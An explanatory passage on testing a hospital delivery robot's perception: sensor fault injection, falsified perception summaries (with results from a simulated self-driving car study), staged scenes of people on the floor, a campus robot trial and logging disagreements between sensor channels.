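6. Save all settings and random seeds, so that engineers can repeat the test after a software update. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulation, includes both in its definition of a test.

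Testers should include faults that develop slowly, such as a lens fogging up. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a fault injector for simulated robots that can produce both instant and gradual failures.

Testers can inject sensor errors without changing the recognition software. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a test on a simulated indoor robot in which a small program intercepts the messages from the lidar or camera and corrupts, drops or delays them. A settings file specifies the sensor, the type of error, its size and how often it occurs.

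Four faults, three severities and two durations give 24 tests per channel, or 72 for three channels tested one at a time. Testing every combination of faults in two channels takes another 3 × 24 × 24 = 1,728 tests, so it makes sense to begin with combinations that a shared cause could produce.

When one channel is faulty, the robot passes if its summary still lists "person" as a possible explanation of the heap and the robot acts accordingly. When two are faulty, the robot may no longer be able to identify the person in its summary. It should then mark the missing readings as unknown and slow down, and its protective stop must still work.

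### Injecting errors into the summary

Testers can also skip the sensors and falsify the summary that a robot's perception software passes to its control software, to find out what the robot does when all its redundancy has failed. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated self-driving car in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. The car had to cross a street without traffic lights, through a gap between five vehicles that had the right of way and reached up to 54 km/h.

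They ran 9,661 simulations with injected errors and 8,695 without. The errors covered 200 combinations of type, setting, probability (1% to 50%) and persistence. Every run included ordinary sensor noise. The car collided in about 1% of the runs without injected errors. Injecting errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision and reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 m to 7.02 m.

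| Injected error | Collision odds compared with no injection | Reduction in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle missing | 5.2 times | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 times | 1.85 m |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.5 times | 1.72 m |
| Vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 times | 1.60 m |
| Late information | 1.8 times | 1.11 m |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |

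The size and direction of an error mattered as much as its type. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating all positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but the same rotation to the left made no clear difference, probably because of the direction of the traffic. These numbers therefore apply only to this crossing and this simple control software.

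The distance results need caution. In about half of the runs with injection, the software decided once, at the start, whether to activate the error for the whole run. The average probability of activation was 18%, so about 82% of these runs should have contained no injected error. If those error-free runs had matched the ones without injection, the average closest distance could not have fallen below 7.05 m, even if the car had touched another vehicle in all the rest. The reported average is 6.89 m, so something besides the injected errors must have shortened the distances. Perhaps it was a side effect of the injection software; a control run with the software on and no fault would show whether it was. The collision results are more convincing, because the odds of a collision did not clearly change at error probabilities of 1% and 5% but rose to 8.5 times at 50%.

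For the delivery robot, the equivalent test is to replace "person" with "laundry bag" in the summary and record whether the robot still stops before contact. To find out whether the redundancy would have prevented the wrong label, testers have to inject the error earlier, into a single channel.

### Staging the difficult scenes

Sensor channels can misread a person under a blanket even when they work perfectly, so testers also have to stage real scenes. Each scene with a person needs a matching one without, or a robot could pass the test by treating everything as a person.

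| Scene | What to vary | Counterpart without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Person lying down | Direction of the body, distance from the wall | Rolled-up mattress |
| Person crouching | Posture, view from behind | Coat over a low stool |
| Person under a blanket | Thickness, time under it, a hand or foot showing | Full laundry bag, cold or fresh from the dryer |
| Person in a wheelchair | Moving or still, legs stretched out | Empty wheelchair |
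| Person behind glass | Door open or closed, reflections | Glass door with nobody behind it |
| Any of these in low light | Night lighting, glare from a doorway | The same object in the same light |

An ordinary mannequin is unsuitable for the blanket scene because it doesn't warm the cloth or breathe, so the thermal camera and radar would miss it for a reason that does not apply to a patient. Volunteers can lie under the blanket for one minute in some trials and 20 minutes in others. If the robot detects 60 different volunteers in 60 trials, the testers can be 95% sure that it misses fewer than about 5% of people in this scene. Sixty trials with the same volunteer would be much weaker evidence.

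Recordings let engineers repeat a scene with each software version, but few show people on the floor from a robot's position. The dataset in *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* includes 25,323 frames from a robot patrolling two laboratories, along with the robot's position, but covers only 32 encounters with people on the floor. *Vision-Based Fallen Person Detection for the Elderly* reported no known public dataset in 2017 and introduced its own, recorded in six rooms of a home-like setting and in an office-like one, using a stereo camera on a robot that was moved by hand.

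Neither set of recordings includes thermal or radar data, or shows a hospital corridor at night. Large public datasets with several kinds of sensor, such as nuScenes and Waymo's, come from cars on roads. To test the case of the person under the blanket, the hospital or the manufacturer would probably have to make its own recordings.

### A robot on a university campus

Staged scenes cover only situations the testers have thought of. A trial among the public can reveal others, but the robot first has to be safe enough to take part. In *Rubbing Shoulders With Mobile Service Robots*, Dayoub, Morris and Corke (2015) describe how they got permission to run a 75 kg guide robot at the Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane.

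The researchers judged in their risk assessment that the worst outcome would be the robot falling down a stairwell onto somebody. The university's safety officers worried more about collisions and people's feet, and wanted the robot to have a flashing light and beep constantly. The researchers argued that this would make the robot unwelcome and that the light would confuse its cameras. They were allowed to leave both out, but then had to show that the robot would not hit people.

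The robot ran under these conditions:

- It had to stay at least 1 m from stairs, lifts and emergency exits. One sensor detected magnetic strips under the carpet, and another detected reflective tape on the ceiling. Both were wired directly to the emergency stop, so they worked independently of the navigation software. A broken wire also stopped the robot, and restarting it required a key.
- A separate controller limited its speed to 0.4 m/s.
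- A student supervised it for a probationary period and kept a logbook. After this period had passed without a major incident, the researchers only checked on the robot from time to time.
- Fire wardens learned how to stop the robot and push it aside. The officers had originally wanted it to detect a fire alarm and clear the exits by itself, but the researchers did not trust it to do this reliably.

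Over six months, the robot drove up to 150 km on a research floor, at a public exhibition and in a bookshop. It had little trouble with walking people. Students who sat on the corridor floor with their legs stretched out were harder, because their legs were below the plane of the laser scanner, 30 cm above the floor. A depth camera higher on the robot helped, but even together the two sensors could not detect objects lower than 30 cm within 2 m, so the robot had to detect them from further away and plan a path around them.

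Other problems were harder to foresee. Infrared light from a wall of touch screens blinded the depth camera. The robot bumped into low bookshop shelves until the researchers combined laser data with data from the camera head. It sometimes tried to dock with a vending machine whose edge resembled its charging station. One group of students repeatedly crowded it into a wall for fun. At the exhibition, which drew about 24,000 people, it had so little room that it covered only 987 m and needed an escort to its charger.

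The trial was much more useful for finding such problems than for estimating an accident rate. At 0.4 m/s, 150 km takes about 104 hours. Even if no serious accident happened in that time, the formula from the 2017 paper would show, with 95% confidence, only that such accidents happen less than once every 54 hours.

Dayoub and colleagues do not give totals for contacts or disturbances. A hospital could count both per 100 hours of driving, including bumper contacts, emergency stops, needless calls to nurses and times when the robot blocks somebody for more than ten seconds. If a larger stopping zone reduced contacts from four to one but increased blockages from ten to 60, a hospital that counted only contacts would miss the extra blockages. The robot's log omits people it failed to recognise, so an observer should count the same events during a sample of trips.

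### Using disagreements to plan the next tests

Whenever the channels disagree, the robot should save the data from all of them for a few seconds before and after. Someone can then label these scenes and group them by likely cause, such as darkness, distance or a covered body. The most frequent and most dangerous groups become the basis for new staged scenes. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* takes a similar approach with cameras and lidar, measuring disagreement for each object and using the object's attributes to explain it.

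The log should contain detailed labels. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), a study of medical image analysis, notes that when only two answers are possible, two wrong channels always agree. With more labels, one of the robot's channels might report a laundry bag and the other a rolled-up mattress. Both are wrong, but their disagreement gives the testers a reason to look at the scene.

Hospital fall reports can uncover some of the remaining shared errors. If a nurse finds a patient on the floor, staff can check whether the robot had already passed the patient and what its channels reported. If every channel missed the patient, comparing the channels might never have revealed the error.

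Using all the saved scenes to improve every channel could make the channels' errors more alike. Engineers can instead keep some scenes for testing only, and measure again after each update how often the channels fail together. It is unclear how much of the earlier evidence still counts after an update. Berk and colleagues list the mathematical treatment of such changes as a problem not yet fully solved.
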